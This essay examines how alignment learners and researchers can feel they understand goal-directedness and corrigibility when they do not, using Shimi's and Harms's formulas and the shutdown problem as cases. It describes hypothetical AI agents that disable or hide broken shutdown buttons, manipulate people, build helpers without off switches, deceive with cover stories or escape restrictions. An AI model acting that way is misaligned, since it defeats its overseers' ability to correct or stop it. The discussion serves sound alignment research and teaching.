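A sense of clarity is more dangerous for someone whose job is to keep investigating. In *The seductions of clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it a "thought-terminating heuristic" because people treat it as a sign that they have investigated enough. He argues that anyone who can produce the feeling artificially can make people stop before they find the flaws in what they have been told. Real understanding makes a subject easier to think about, and Nguyen thinks the feeling can be faked by imitating this effect.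 A system of ideas that makes thinking feel easy can therefore seem clear whether or not it is true.

Nguyen is concerned with manipulators, but alignment learners can have this problem without one. A well-written introduction to corrigibility might enable a reader to quickly sort proposals into corrigible and incorrigible ones, and the ease of sorting would feel like understanding. This example extends Nguyen's argument, which is philosophical, not experimental.

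His argument does point to a difference between learners and experimental participants, who had to write an explanation whether or not they felt the need. A learner reading alone stops when she feels she has understood, so she never writes the explanation that might have changed her mind.

### Whether scientists are exposed too

Ylikoski argues that scientists suffer from the illusion too, even though they are trained to explain things. One of his reasons is that they think with the same minds as everybody else. Scientific instruments and standards of evidence improve their data, but mostly don't help them judge whether they have understood an explanation.

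He also thinks explanations get surprisingly little attention in science. Journals have guidelines for presenting data and methods but not explanations, which usually end up in the discussion section and are often vague or only implied. Students get no formal instruction in explaining either. This complaint applies less to conceptual alignment research, where posts are almost entirely explanation and argument, and readers can criticize them in the comments.

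His next reason applies better. Scientists working on an open question have no expert's explanation to compare with their own, and may not agree on what would count as a correct one, so they find it harder to test themselves than participants in the original experiments did.

Finally, scientists depend on each other. A biologist who uses a statistical method has to judge how well statisticians understand it. She can't judge this from her own sense of understanding, so she has to go by their reputation and the general standing of their field. A newcomer to alignment does this constantly, for example when she accepts that a well-known researcher has shown some proposal to be hopeless.

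Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, is more optimistic about this dependence. He argues that science succeeds despite the limits of individual scientists because they learn to draw on other people's understanding and leave parts of the explanation to them. He also asks whether laypeople and young children do something similar. But leaving the explanation to others only works if someone has it. A biologist can trust a statistician's method because the statistician could derive it. A learner studying corrigibility may follow references from post to post and find that each relies on the next for the explanation.

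Ylikoski presents his claims about scientists as empirical hypotheses, and he did not measure the illusion in any scientists. His argument makes it plausible that researchers have the illusion, but gives little evidence of how common or severe it is among them.

He is also cautious about remedies. Making explanations more explicit might help, since people would get more practice and a better idea of what a finished explanation looks like. But he knew of no studies of whether this improves people's judgment of their own understanding, and research on reading comprehension made him doubtful, because readers find it hard to learn to judge how well they have understood a text. Fisher and Keil's results give his doubts some support, since their participants still overrated their own arguments after practicing rating arguments and receiving corrections.

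### What education changes

In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil asked whether people who know more about a field are better at judging what they can explain in it. Expertise made people more confident that they could explain many different things, but when they wrote full explanations, they were surprised by the limits of their understanding.

The effect of education depended on the subject. In the first experiment, which used topics people were merely familiar with, those with more education judged their understanding accurately. In the second, educated people overestimated how well they understood topics from their college major. The third experiment found that this happened because they didn't realize how much detailed knowledge they had forgotten.

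That could plausibly happen with mathematics. A graduate who took a course in game theory may remember that every game has an equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. The theorem she learned applies to games with finitely many players and strategies, provided that players may choose at random. Without randomness, even rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium. She once knew these conditions and could prove the theorem, but now she remembers having understood it better than she remembers the conditions. If she reads an argument that models a person and an AI system as two players, it may feel familiar, and she may miss a condition that it depends on.

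This explanation only partly applies to learning alignment. A newcomer who first read about corrigibility last month has had little time to forget the details, and may never have known them. The curse of expertise should therefore affect the mathematics she learned earlier more than the concepts she is learning now. She also can't count on the accuracy that educated people showed in the first experiment, because she lacks years of familiarity with agency and corrigibility.

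She has written hundreds of proofs, which gives her an advantage over most people in these studies. Rozenblit and Keil thought that people overrate their explanations partly because they seldom have to produce any. She has probably often felt sure of a proof, then found a missing step when she wrote it out. If this taught her to distrust the feeling of understanding in general, she should also be less likely to overrate her understanding of corrigibility. Nobody has tested whether the lesson transfers. The result about college majors is a reason for doubt, since those people had presumably spent years writing essays and sitting exams in the subjects they overrated.

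She has also learned from proofs to look for one kind of failure, a conclusion that doesn't follow from the definitions. But she could define an agent, prove that such agents resist being switched off, and check every line of the proof without learning whether her definition counts a dog as an agent and excludes a river.

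## What does false clarity about agency look like?

Adam Shimi came to alignment research with a doctorate in theoretical computer science. In 2021 he made this kind of mistake with goal-directedness, writing precise formulas for it without checking closely enough that they fit the idea. Another researcher objected in the comments, and Shimi came to agree with him.

*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (Shimi, August 2021) begins by describing how such a failure feels. An argument "just clicked" and made everything clearer. Later it seems less tight, or a colleague finds a flaw in it, or people turn out to disagree about what its terms mean, which makes it trivially right on one reading and trivially wrong on another. The researcher now knows that the argument fails, but he can't explain the failure in a way that would help anyone else. He remembers that mathematics gave him ways to check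 his work during his PhD, and decides that he should have been formal from the start.

Shimi wrote that passage in the second person and didn't say which idea had clicked, so it may combine several occasions, but he said he regularly feels this way. He used his own work on goal-directedness as an example of what can go wrong when the researcher then turns to equations.

### Four numbers for a goal

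In *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (2021), Shimi tried to capture goal-directedness using only a system's behavior. To simplify the problem, he assumed we know what the system would do in every situation, and left for later the question of how to find that out.

Take the dog that finds the kitchen door shut and goes round through the garden. For Shimi, a goal is a set of states to reach in each environment, such as all the states in which the dog is at its bowl. He gave each possible goal four numbers:

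- Complexity is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal. The goal has to be simpler than the system itself, which rules out "goals" such as ending up wherever this dog happens to end up.
- Generalization is how often the dog reaches the bowl from different starting points and in different environments, minus a correction for how easily it would get there by moving at random.
- Efficiency compares the number of steps on the best route with the number the dog takes.
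- Explainability is how closely the dog's moves match the ones favored by a program trained to reach the bowl.

He also wanted to compare explainability with how well a simple mechanical model predicts the behavior. A dog that only walked towards the smell of food would stay at the shut door, so in this case the goal predicts better.

Shimi knew that parts of this were unfinished. He didn't know how to choose the threshold used to correct for random success, or how much better than random the trained program should be. He had also already retreated from an earlier version, which presented mostly the same formulas as a behavioral definition of goal-directedness. In the new one, he said he wasn't proposing a definition, only "sufficient statistics" that should be enough to clear up most questions about goal-directedness.

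But "sufficient statistic" has a strict technical meaning. Suppose we toss a bent coin 100 times to estimate how likely it is to land heads. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic because once we know it, also knowing the order of the tosses wouldn't improve our estimate.

John Wentworth, who was working on his own account of agency, pointed out in the comments that to call his numbers a sufficient statistic for goal-directedness, Shimi would have to show that nothing else about the system could matter once we know them. Shimi had argued only that they were relevant. He replied that he did understand what a sufficient statistic was, which probably made him "even more guilty". He had meant something looser, and he offered to change the wording.

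Wentworth thought he was still missing something, and picked out the formula behind explainability. At each step, it measures how much worse the dog's move is than the best one available, as a fraction of the best move's value:

$$\frac{\max_a q(s,a) - q(s,a')}{\max_a q(s,a)}$$

Here $q(s,a)$ is the value of making move $a$ in situation $s$, and $a'$ is the move the dog actually makes. Suppose going through the garden has a value of 10 and scratching at the door has a value of 8. A dog that scratches at the door deviates from the best move by 2/10, or 0.2. Adding 90 to both values leaves the garden better by 2 points, so the values still describe the same preferences, but the deviation falls to 2/100, or 0.02. The same goal now seems to fit the same behavior much better.

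Fixing this one formula wouldn't have answered Wentworth's objection that nothing in the idea of goal-directedness had led Shimi to these formulas instead of others. Shimi could have used logarithms or a weighted average. If several formulas seem equally plausible and give different answers, at least one is wrong, and whoever is choosing doesn't yet understand the idea well enough to measure it. Wentworth called Shimi's numbers proxies, and expected them to stop tracking goal-directedness if anyone optimized a system to score well on them.

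They then talked privately, and Shimi reported that he now agreed. He compared the arguments for a definition to a set of equations and the definition to their solution. If the equations have many solutions, it is misleading to pick one and call it *the* solution. He went back to look for arguments that would leave only one definition.

Nobody asked Shimi to rate his understanding before and after, so we can't tell how much he had overrated it. The exchange does show which gaps he had noticed. He had doubts about the thresholds in his formulas, but he doesn't seem to have asked why he should use those formulas at all. He also knew what the technical term meant and used it anyway for something weaker.

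By August 2021, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi was calling his ideas of the past year "confused and confusing". A commenter raised another hard case, in which a goal-directed system could behave in any way at all for a while to deceive someone. Shimi answered that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge the system before then.

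### Why mathematics can make it worse

Shimi calls his mistake "obsessive formalization". A researcher who is tired of vague discussion rushes to a formula and then studies it. He is so relieved to be doing mathematics again that he doesn't properly check whether the formula captures the original idea.

Correct proofs about the formula won't alert him to a bad fit, and each one will probably make him more confident.

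Correlation is a familiar example. If someone wants to know how well she can predict a town's electricity use from the temperature, she might calculate the correlation between them. People use electricity for heating on cold days and for cooling on hot days, so the correlation could be close to zero even though temperature is a very good predictor. Her arithmetic is correct, so she can find the mistake only by checking whether correlation measures what she wanted to know.

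*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* also warns against judging a definition by the standards of mathematics. Mathematicians value elegance and generality, but an elegant definition is worse if it leaves out something important about goals. Shimi thinks that most deconfusion needs only basic tools, such as graphs and probability, but that newcomers come to believe they need far more. Such a newcomer could spend a year learning advanced mathematics and feel that she was getting closer to understanding agency.

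He advises people like himself to be suspicious when a formalization makes them feel certain. They can imagine that it is wrong and look for where it fails, list things that do and don't fit the concept before writing any formulas, or build several models that contradict each other so that they can't simply settle on one.

He expects this advice to do the most harm to people from philosophy and the social sciences other than economics. If their field rarely uses formal models or frowns on them, he encourages them to build more. For example, a philosophy graduate might say that a system is goal-directed if it "robustly tends towards an end". She could keep defending this definition by adjusting what she means by "robustly". But if she writes a small program that moves a dot around a grid, she has to decide whether a dot that always moves left has the goal of reaching the left edge. The dot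 gets there from every starting point, so she must either accept that it is goal-directed or change her definition.

Shimi's own case also supports this advice. Wentworth could show that adding a constant to a formula changed the answer, which he couldn't have done with the sentence "the dog's behavior fits its goal".

### Trying "goal" on three systems

Wentworth's remedy is to start from what people need the concept for. Shimi had written a post arguing that he could work on goal-directedness without starting there. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021), he wrote that he had been wrong and that the mistake had slowed him down. He had followed tangents with no way to check whether they were relevant, and had missed lines of research that even a quick look at the applications suggested.

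One way to test a definition of goal-directedness is to check it against the argument for instrumental convergence. If goal-directedness is what leads systems to preserve themselves and acquire resources, a definition that gives a low score to a system that could behave this way must be wrong. Shimi had no such test for the original formulas.

In a comment on *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Wentworth added that he generally doesn't expect to clarify a concept with fewer than three uses, and compared the process to finding a point on a map by triangulation. The uses should be as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing. The researcher finds a constraint in one case where it is easy to see, then tries it on the others.

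Wentworth doesn't apply this to "goal" in the comment, but a learner could start with a thermostat, a bacterium and an average chess player.

We could say that a thermostat tries to keep the room close to 68 degrees. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett replaces this with a rule: the switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The rule predicts everything the thermostat does without mentioning a goal. This suggests that a goal should help us predict something that a simple rule about the mechanism doesn't.

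The bacterium is *E. coli*, which Wentworth discusses as a case of agency in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). It finds sugar by swimming straight for longer when the concentration is rising and turning in a random direction more often when it isn't. This rule is also simple, so the constraint from the thermostat implies that the bacterium has no goal either. Anyone who thinks it has a goal must either find another difference between the bacterium and the thermostat or give up the constraint.

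The bacterium raises a new problem. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't digest, so we have to ask whether its goal is to reach food or to reach whatever triggers its receptors. In water that contains only sugar, both goals predict the same behavior. The thermostat has this problem too. If someone puts a lamp next to it, the sensor stays warm while the room gets cold, and we have to say whether it was trying to heat the room or the sensor.

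The chess player comes from *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, where Shimi mentions average players as an example of systems that are goal-directed but not very competent. Suppose she always plays a grandmaster and always loses. On Shimi's generalization number, the goal of winning would score close to zero because she never wins. The goal of losing would also score close to zero, so the number wouldn't distinguish her goal from its opposite. Losing scores this low because Shimi subtracts for goals that random moves would reach, and random moves also lose to a grandmaster.

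Explainability would do better, since the chess player's moves look much more like attempts to win than attempts to lose. But in *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, Shimi guessed that generalization should matter most for deciding a system's main goal, and the chess player is evidence against that guess. Shimi later described looking for cases where his formalization gave a goal and its opposite nearly the same score, which is a good way to find examples like this one.

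A learner who had thought only about the chess player might have defined a goal as something a person has in mind, and never faced the other two problems. She might also end up with more than one concept. According to the philosopher Samir Okasha, biologists and philosophers attribute goals to organisms in three contexts. Two of these are an old debate about why living things in general seem goal-directed and the question of whether nonhuman animals are capable of goal-directed behavior.

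Researchers have not settled the question since Shimi's posts. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal measure of goal-directedness and gives algorithms for computing it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A newcomer who reads only one of these papers could easily think the question is settled.

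### Names that seem to explain

People can also feel they understand agency without writing any formulas, just because the words sound right. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that suggestive technical names give the whole field this false sense of understanding. He quotes an old memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

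Turner applies this to words such as "reward" and "agent". In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training process uses to make a system's recent actions more or less likely in future. The word suggests that the system wants the number, but training with it doesn't guarantee that. Turner also thinks researchers often call a system an "agent" because they trained it with reinforcement learning, and the word then implies that it has a will of its own.

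He made this error himself, even though he had read an earlier essay about it, and he estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games". The figure is a guess and he is only one person, but his experience suggests that knowing about the problem isn't enough to avoid it.

Some commenters agreed that the names mislead people but rejected Turner's larger claim that much of the case for expecting AI accidents depends on those names. One replaced the word "reward" in an argument with a description of what happens in training and said the argument still worked. Turner disagreed because he thought the word made some guesses about a system's long-term goals seem more likely than they were.

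Another commenter preferred to challenge arguments rather than word choice. They said that by "expectation" they meant a weighted average, and they didn't want to have to prove this every time they used the word. Turner replied that he had concluded people were confused only after talking to them and finding mistakes that matched their wording.

A third reply raises a more serious problem for Turner's remedy, which is to privately replace "optimal" with a longer phrase about the actions with the highest expected utility given the beliefs we attribute to a system. The commenter asked what a belief is, and how we would know we had attributed the right ones. Long phrases can make us think we know what we are talking about when we don't. This one also contains "utility", which is on Turner's own list of misleading words.

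The most useful suggestion for a learner was to ask for an example instead of a definition. People often use a word sensibly but define it badly, so a bad definition doesn't show that they are confused. If someone says that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world", the commenter would ask for a typical case, such as an AI that tries to make as many left shoes as possible. They can then apply the argument to that case and ask, for instance, whether anything like current AI would "want" shoes in the relevant sense.

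Turner also found it odd that people worry about "goal-directed optimizers", admit that they don't know what these are, and set out to deconfuse the term. One commenter compared this to deconfusing the concept of a chair. Another replied that current AI agents already fit the ordinary description of pursuing goals. They could both be right, since we can recognize chairs without a deeper theory of them. If so, a learner who feels she is about to discover what agency really is may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

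### What a mentor could notice

Suppose a student writes: "A robot vacuum is goal-directed, because it keeps going until the floor is clean. Goal-directed systems resist shutdown, since they can't reach their goals if they are off. So an intelligent enough robot vacuum would resist shutdown." The argument reads well, and she may feel clear about it.

A mentor could first notice that "goal-directed" changes meaning between the student's two sentences. It first describes what the vacuum does, then a system that works out what shutdown would do to its plans. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* makes a similar distinction between how a machine behaves and how it works inside, and points out that the two don't always match. If the student puts her first meaning into her second sentence, she gets "systems that keep going until the floor is clean resist shutdown", which she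 probably doesn't believe.

The student uses "intelligent enough" in place of a step in the argument. They haven't said how getting better at cleaning floors would lead a vacuum to find out that it has an off switch, or to do anything about it. McDermott's trick makes the missing step easier to notice, because "a robot vacuum with enough G0034 would resist shutdown" doesn't sound like an explanation.

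She also hasn't tried her definition on a hard case, such as the many robot vacuums that drive back to their charging docks when the battery runs low. If that counts as resisting shutdown, resisting shutdown takes very little intelligence. If it doesn't, because the vacuum is only following a rule about its battery, she has to explain why cleaning until the floor is clean isn't also just following a rule.

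These signs don't prove that a student is more confused than anyone else, since experts' writing has the same faults. Shimi's formulas didn't handle the case of an average chess player well, though he had spent far longer on goal-directedness than most students have. A mentor who notices one of these signs can ask the student about it, and will learn more from the answer than from the sign itself.

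## What does false clarity about corrigibility look like?

The student who argued that a robot vacuum would resist shutdown may think the fix is obvious: "Just make the AI not mind being switched off." Researchers have worked out a very similar proposal in mathematical detail, so we can see what her sentence leaves out.

Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong examined the proposal in *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that introduced the term to AI research. They studied a simple case called the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't stop them from pressing it, and doesn't try to get them to press it. The agent always picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

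### What "not mind" means in numbers

A mentor could ask the student how much shutdown should be worth to the agent. Suppose running is worth 10, being shut down is worth 0, and there is a one-half chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected value is 5. If it disables the button, it will certainly keep running and get 10. It would therefore give up as much as 5 worth of time or resources to disable the button, so it clearly minds being shut down.

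The student might instead make shutdown attractive by setting its value at 20. The agent's expected value is now 15 if it leaves the button alone and 20 if someone is certain to press it. It would give up as much as 5 of that value to make the press certain, perhaps by frightening people into pressing the button.

So the two outcomes have to be worth the same. But the student can't just set both to 10 and leave them there, because the value of running depends on what the agent does. If it finds a way to make running worth 12, shutdown at 10 is again the worse outcome, and the agent would pay up to 1 to avoid it. She needs a correction that changes with the agent's actions. Armstrong had proposed one, known as utility indifference. In simplified notation, the agent's value is

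$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + \theta(a) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

$$\theta(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

Here $U_N$ is the value of running normally, $U_S$ is the value of shutting down properly, and $a$ is what the agent does before it finds out whether anyone will press the button. The correction $\theta(a)$ is the value the agent expects from running minus the value it expects from shutting down. In the first example it is 10 − 0 = 10, and in the second it is 10 − 20 = −10. In both examples, the agent now expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any value to cause or prevent a press.

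The correction makes the agent indifferent to being shut down, which seems to be what the student asked for, but it also leaves the agent indifferent to whether anyone can shut it down. Suppose the shutdown button is broken, and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. If the agent leaves the button broken, it keeps running and gets 10. If it repairs the button, it gets 9.9 whether it runs or is shut down, because the correction makes the two equal. So it leaves the button broken and has no reason to tell anyone.

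The same goes for any helper programs the agent builds. If giving a helper a shutdown button lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent will leave the button out, and the helper may keep running after people switch off the agent.

The correction can also give the agent an incentive to do what philosophers call managing the news, which means arranging to get good news without improving the outcome. Suppose the agent manages a greenhouse, where running is worth 20 if the harvest is good and 0 if it fails, with equal chances. It could install an alarm that makes people press the button when the harvest has failed, and only then. With the alarm, the harvest is good whenever nobody presses the button, so the formula values running at 20 and raises the value of shutdown to match. The agent now expects 20 instead of 10, so it would give up as much as 10 to install the alarm, even though the alarm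 doesn't improve the harvest.

We could fix this by asking what running would have been worth in the same situation if nobody had pressed the button. A failed harvest then counts as 0 again, and the alarm is worthless to the agent. But the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't give up 0.1 for anything that is useful only after shutdown, such as leaving instructions for watering the plants by hand.

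The student's sentence omits that Soares and his colleagues described the problem as wide open and wanted a corrigible system to do more than tolerate shutdown. They also wanted it to avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, to repair safety measures or at least report that they are broken, and to make sure that any successors are corrigible too.

Her idea was reasonable enough that four researchers thought it worth a paper. Her mistake was adding the word "just", which made it sound simple. She probably also never pictured a broken button, much as most people never picture the pipe behind a toilet.

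### A challenge to write the principles down

In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave readers a chance to say more than one sentence about corrigibility. He had published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, and the top-rated comment claimed that many others could have written a similar list. In response, he asked readers to write a better list of corrigibility principles than the one he would publish in a day or so. His list was going to be part of his next "tag", or turn, in an online story he was co-writing.

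He wanted principles that engineers could build into an AI with one limited task to keep it from destroying the world while doing the task. His examples included low impact, shutdownability and myopia (roughly, caring only about the near future). He didn't expect the test to persuade anyone, and said he couldn't pass many tests that other people might design around something they found easy.

The answers differed in kind. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, spent about 40 minutes listing 15 mostly technical safeguards, such as a penalty for acquiring resources and small external systems that react quickly to unusual behavior. Lauro Langosco mostly described how a corrigible AI behaves: it doesn't prevent people from shutting it down, doesn't deceive them, and stops to notify them if it finds a flaw in its own design. Another reader wrote about special hardware, guarded networks and switches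 that cut the power, assuming everyone else would cover the inside of the AI. Somebody asked which kind of answer Yudkowsky wanted, because some of his examples seemed to describe the AI's behavior and others to advise its engineers.

Several principles sounded clear until someone replied to them, as in Builder/Breaker, an exercise in which one person proposes a plan and another looks for counterexamples. Kulveit suggested an AI whose ultimate goal is to stop existing, with finishing its task as the simplest way to achieve that. A reader objected that a powerful AI with this goal might destroy the world to prevent anyone from ever rebuilding it. This is an extreme version of the agent that values shutdown at 20. Another person defended the idea by comparing the AI to a good teacher, who aims to make herself unnecessary but doesn't leave on the first day. This comparison describes what we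 want from the AI without explaining how to make the AI want it.

Another reader proposed that an AI should prefer actions whose effects are easy to undo, with effects measured against what would have happened if it had done nothing. If its owner asks it to put a strawberry on the bottom plate of a stack, it should set the other plates aside instead of smashing them. Someone replied that the AI could also ignore the request until its owner gave up and put the strawberry there himself, since there would then be nothing to undo.

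The reader who wrote about hardware compared the AI to a contractor who submits a plan for approval. Someone answered that a human contractor is harmless while he is still thinking. But an AI that wants to produce a good plan could do better with more computing power and information, so it might try to break out of its restrictions before anyone had a plan to review.

One of the most detailed lists of principles came from someone who said they didn't know what concept Yudkowsky meant by "corrigibility", or even whether he meant one coherent concept. They also noticed conflicts between their own principles. For example, an AI can't avoid accidentally affecting distant things unless it thinks about them, which another principle forbids. They proposed choosing tasks where the conflict doesn't come up, and otherwise having the AI report an error. They expected an AI following the whole list to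 do nothing useful at first.

One reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, called Kulveit's list the best so far. A commenter hoped Yudkowsky and Christiano would grade the other answers, but they don't seem to have done so. Yudkowsky then published his own version, which someone reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, after the fictional civilization that had worked out the principles. A reader who later compared it with Kulveit's list and one by John Wentworth thought the differences were mostly a matter of taste.

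The challenge tested how many principles people could think of, not whether they overrated their understanding. Many began by warning that they were amateurs or had written in a hurry. We don't know how confident they were before they started, or how many other readers felt they understood corrigibility, tried to write a list and gave up.

### Why Christiano didn't want a list

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a list of properties was the wrong approach. He didn't see what anyone would do with a long list of items like "shuts down when asked". He wanted to know what makes a system corrigible, either in how people produce it or how it operates. This is close to the difference between listing what a zipper does and explaining why its teeth stay together.

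He gave the example of a helper who breaks a valuable vase while cleaning your house. The helper could:

1. tell you about it;
2. clean up the pieces and say nothing;
3. put something else in the vase's place and deny knowing about it if you ask;
4. buy a new vase that looks the same and invent an elaborate story to cover it up.

You would rate the first option above the second, and the second above the third. You would like the fourth least if you understood it, but you don't notice anything wrong, so you rate it highest. A system trained to get good ratings could therefore end up near either end of the list. Christiano calls systems near the first option corrigible and those near the fourth incorrigible. He thinks the distinction is "crisp" because it doesn't depend on exactly where we draw the line.

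The example suggests another problem with checking an AI against a list of properties. If "reports breakages" were on the list and you looked round the house, you would see an unbroken vase, and you couldn't tell from that whether the AI reports breakages.

One reader said that this gave them a better intuition for why corrigibility might be natural than anything else they had read. Another asked what "crisp" meant, and why a few badly rated options in the middle would protect us from an AI that could go straight to the fourth. Christiano explained that he meant two regions with a gap between them. Someone then asked whether the gap would exist in the real world, where an AI can vary its behavior in far more ways than just how well it hides a vase. Two regions separated along one dimension can still be connected through others.

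Christiano replied that he couldn't write down any mathematical description in which the two regions are separate, and that if anyone could, "we'd probably be done". He still thought there was a real difference in why people rate the two kinds of behavior highly. Four years earlier, he had written in a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that if there is a useful concept like corrigibility, nobody had pinned it down yet.

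So Christiano knew roughly where his explanation stopped. The vase example is easy to follow and seems complete, so someone who read only that might not know the explanation had a limit, and could come away with false clarity.

### Max Harms and his own account

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, found serious mistakes in his own published account of corrigibility. For most of his career, he had thought of it as a grab-bag of properties that sounded nice but were hard to get. In 2023 he revisited the subject and decided he had been deeply confused. He set out his new view in *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), the introduction to a series of posts he wrote independently of MIRI. He now thought corrigibility was a single, fairly simple property that produces obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to be shut down.

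CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", which means making corrigibility an AI's only top-level goal. An AI that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist shutdown, and Harms proposed CAST to remove that conflict. A CAST AI would still work on cancer if the people in charge of it asked, because doing what they ask is part of being corrigible. Harms also hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its remaining flaws, so its makers wouldn't need to get everything right the first time.

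Max Harms suspected that many researchers who came across corrigibility would "mistakenly believe that they understand it" and think they were building it into their systems. He also doubted his own mathematical measure of corrigibility. He said it almost certainly didn't capture what he meant, and he called the post that introduced it "Formal (Faux) Corrigibility".

In their 2025 paper *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Harms and Ram Potham applied the proposal to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and called it a necessary paradigm shift. On November 14, *AI Corrigibility Debate* presented a recorded conversation between Harms and Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who doubted that the plan would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early enough attempt. Five days later, Harms published a post about serious flaws in his own account.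 *0. CAST* now includes a note that his attempted formalism "failed catastrophically".

The worst flaw was in the formula. Harms had wanted the AI to maximize people's power, which he measured by how much better things turn out for someone when their actions express their values than when their actions express some other, random values. In his simplified version, the AI chooses a rule $f$ that maximizes

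$$E_{v,v'}\big[\,v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\,\big]$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are two sets of values drawn at random. The rule $f$ takes the person's actual values, then the values their actions express, and returns an outcome. Both terms use $v$ to score that outcome. In the first, the person's actions also express $v$, while in the second they express $v'$. Harms reasoned that the AI would do best by going along with whatever values people's actions expressed, which would make it obedient.

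To see what went wrong, suppose people want tea or coffee with equal probability, and the right drink is worth 10 to them, the wrong drink 0, and having their house burned down −100. An obedient AI always brings the drink people ask for, so the first term is always 10. The second term averages 5, because a drink chosen according to other values is right half the time. The AI scores 10 − 5 = 5.

An AI would score much higher than the obedient one if it could tell which drink people really want and burned down the house whenever they asked for it. If they ask for the other drink, it brings that one. In the first term, half the cases are worth −100 and half are worth 10, for an average of −45. In the second term, requests always match what people want, so the house always burns down and the average is −100. The score is −45 − (−100) = 55, compared with 5 for the obedient AI. Since people usually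 ask for what they want, this AI would burn down nearly every house.

The minus sign is the problem because it rewards the AI for making the second term as low as possible. In Harms's own version of the example, an AI ruined the universe, and his main advice to readers was not to trust his math. He considered removing the second term, but then an AI given unclear instructions might gather power useful for most goals until it found out which goal the person had. He decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale.

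He found this flaw about 17 months after publishing the formula, while working through a toy problem that a LessWrong user called Towards_Keeperhood had asked him about. None of the other researchers who read his work seem to have noticed the flaw. He added that not many people had examined the math and that, as far as he knew, nobody else at MIRI had checked it seriously.

Harms had warned that the formula was probably wrong, so he wasn't simply overconfident about it. But a general warning like "this probably doesn't capture what I mean" doesn't help anyone find the error. It is a bit like the lower ratings in the zipper experiments, which may reflect a general loss of confidence rather than recognition of a particular gap.

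The second flaw was in Harms's comparison of corrigibility to the bottom of a basin. In this metaphor, an AI that starts near the bottom should roll the rest of the way as its makers notice its flaws and it helps to fix them. Gillen convinced him that "near" was misleading, because two AIs might behave almost equally corrigibly and still need completely different designs. Neural networks might even be able to come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it, in which case the last small improvement would require building an almost entirely new kind of mind. The metaphor makes the process easy to picture, which may have kept people from asking what distance in the basin stood for.

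Commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One thought the makers would just have to land in the basin again after each big change, and might not need big changes at all. Another asked how the makers could tell whether they were in it.

Conversations with Gillen and Wentworth led Harms to the third flaw, though he wasn't sure Wentworth agreed with what he wrote about it. Harms's plan relied on people noticing and fixing an AI's problems before they used it. He compares this to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise. An engineer who gets rid of the noise can run the engine to check whether she has also fixed the fault. With a very powerful AI, a failed trial run could be an irreversible catastrophe. Without a good theory of how minds work, its makers might remove one warning sign after another and end up with an AI that only looks safer.

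Harms still defends the proposal itself. He thinks corrigibility is much simpler than human values, that people could more easily recover from getting it slightly wrong, and that mixing it with other goals is dangerous. He would also prefer that nobody build such an AI until people know more about alignment. One supporter of the proposal said they hadn't paid much attention to the formula and didn't see why it would matter for how people build AI now.

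So Harms lost confidence in his formula and his metaphor but apparently not in his grasp of the concept. He may well understand it and have failed only to express it mathematically, as Faraday did with electromagnetism. Or he may find more flaws when he works through the parts he hasn't tried to formalize.

### Are people confused, or do they mean different things?

The people in these disputes may lack understanding without realizing it, or they may each understand something quite well but use the same word for different things.

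There is good evidence that alignment researchers use the word "corrigibility" differently. One commenter on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* quoted Yudkowsky's description of corrigibility as whatever would stop a system from wanting to kill you "after you didn't build it exactly right". Christiano cares about whether an AI keeps people informed and in control. He began his reply to Yudkowsky by saying that they might be using the term differently, and that Yudkowsky could substitute another word. Harms, discussing a method for making AI models easier to correct, asked another researcher to separate "holistic corrigibility" from the narrower property that the method produces. These differences aren't surprising, since Piantadosi, Kidd and their colleagues found that people use even common nouns in different senses.

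Two people might argue about whether corrigibility is simple without disagreeing. One could mean that it is easy to say when an AI has obeyed a shutdown command, while the other could mean that it is hard to say when an AI has manipulated someone.

But differences in what people mean by "corrigible" can't explain why Harms's formula failed. Nobody uses the word for an AI that ruins the universe, and the formula failed by his own standards. The student's sentence also fails by her own standards if she agrees that the AI should have told someone about the broken button.

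Some of these disputes may be between people who understand corrigibility and define it the same way. Harms and Gillen, for example, seem to mean roughly the same thing by it but disagree about whether aiming for it would work. Similarly, two engineers can both understand a bridge's design and disagree about whether it would survive an earthquake. Disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence of an illusion.

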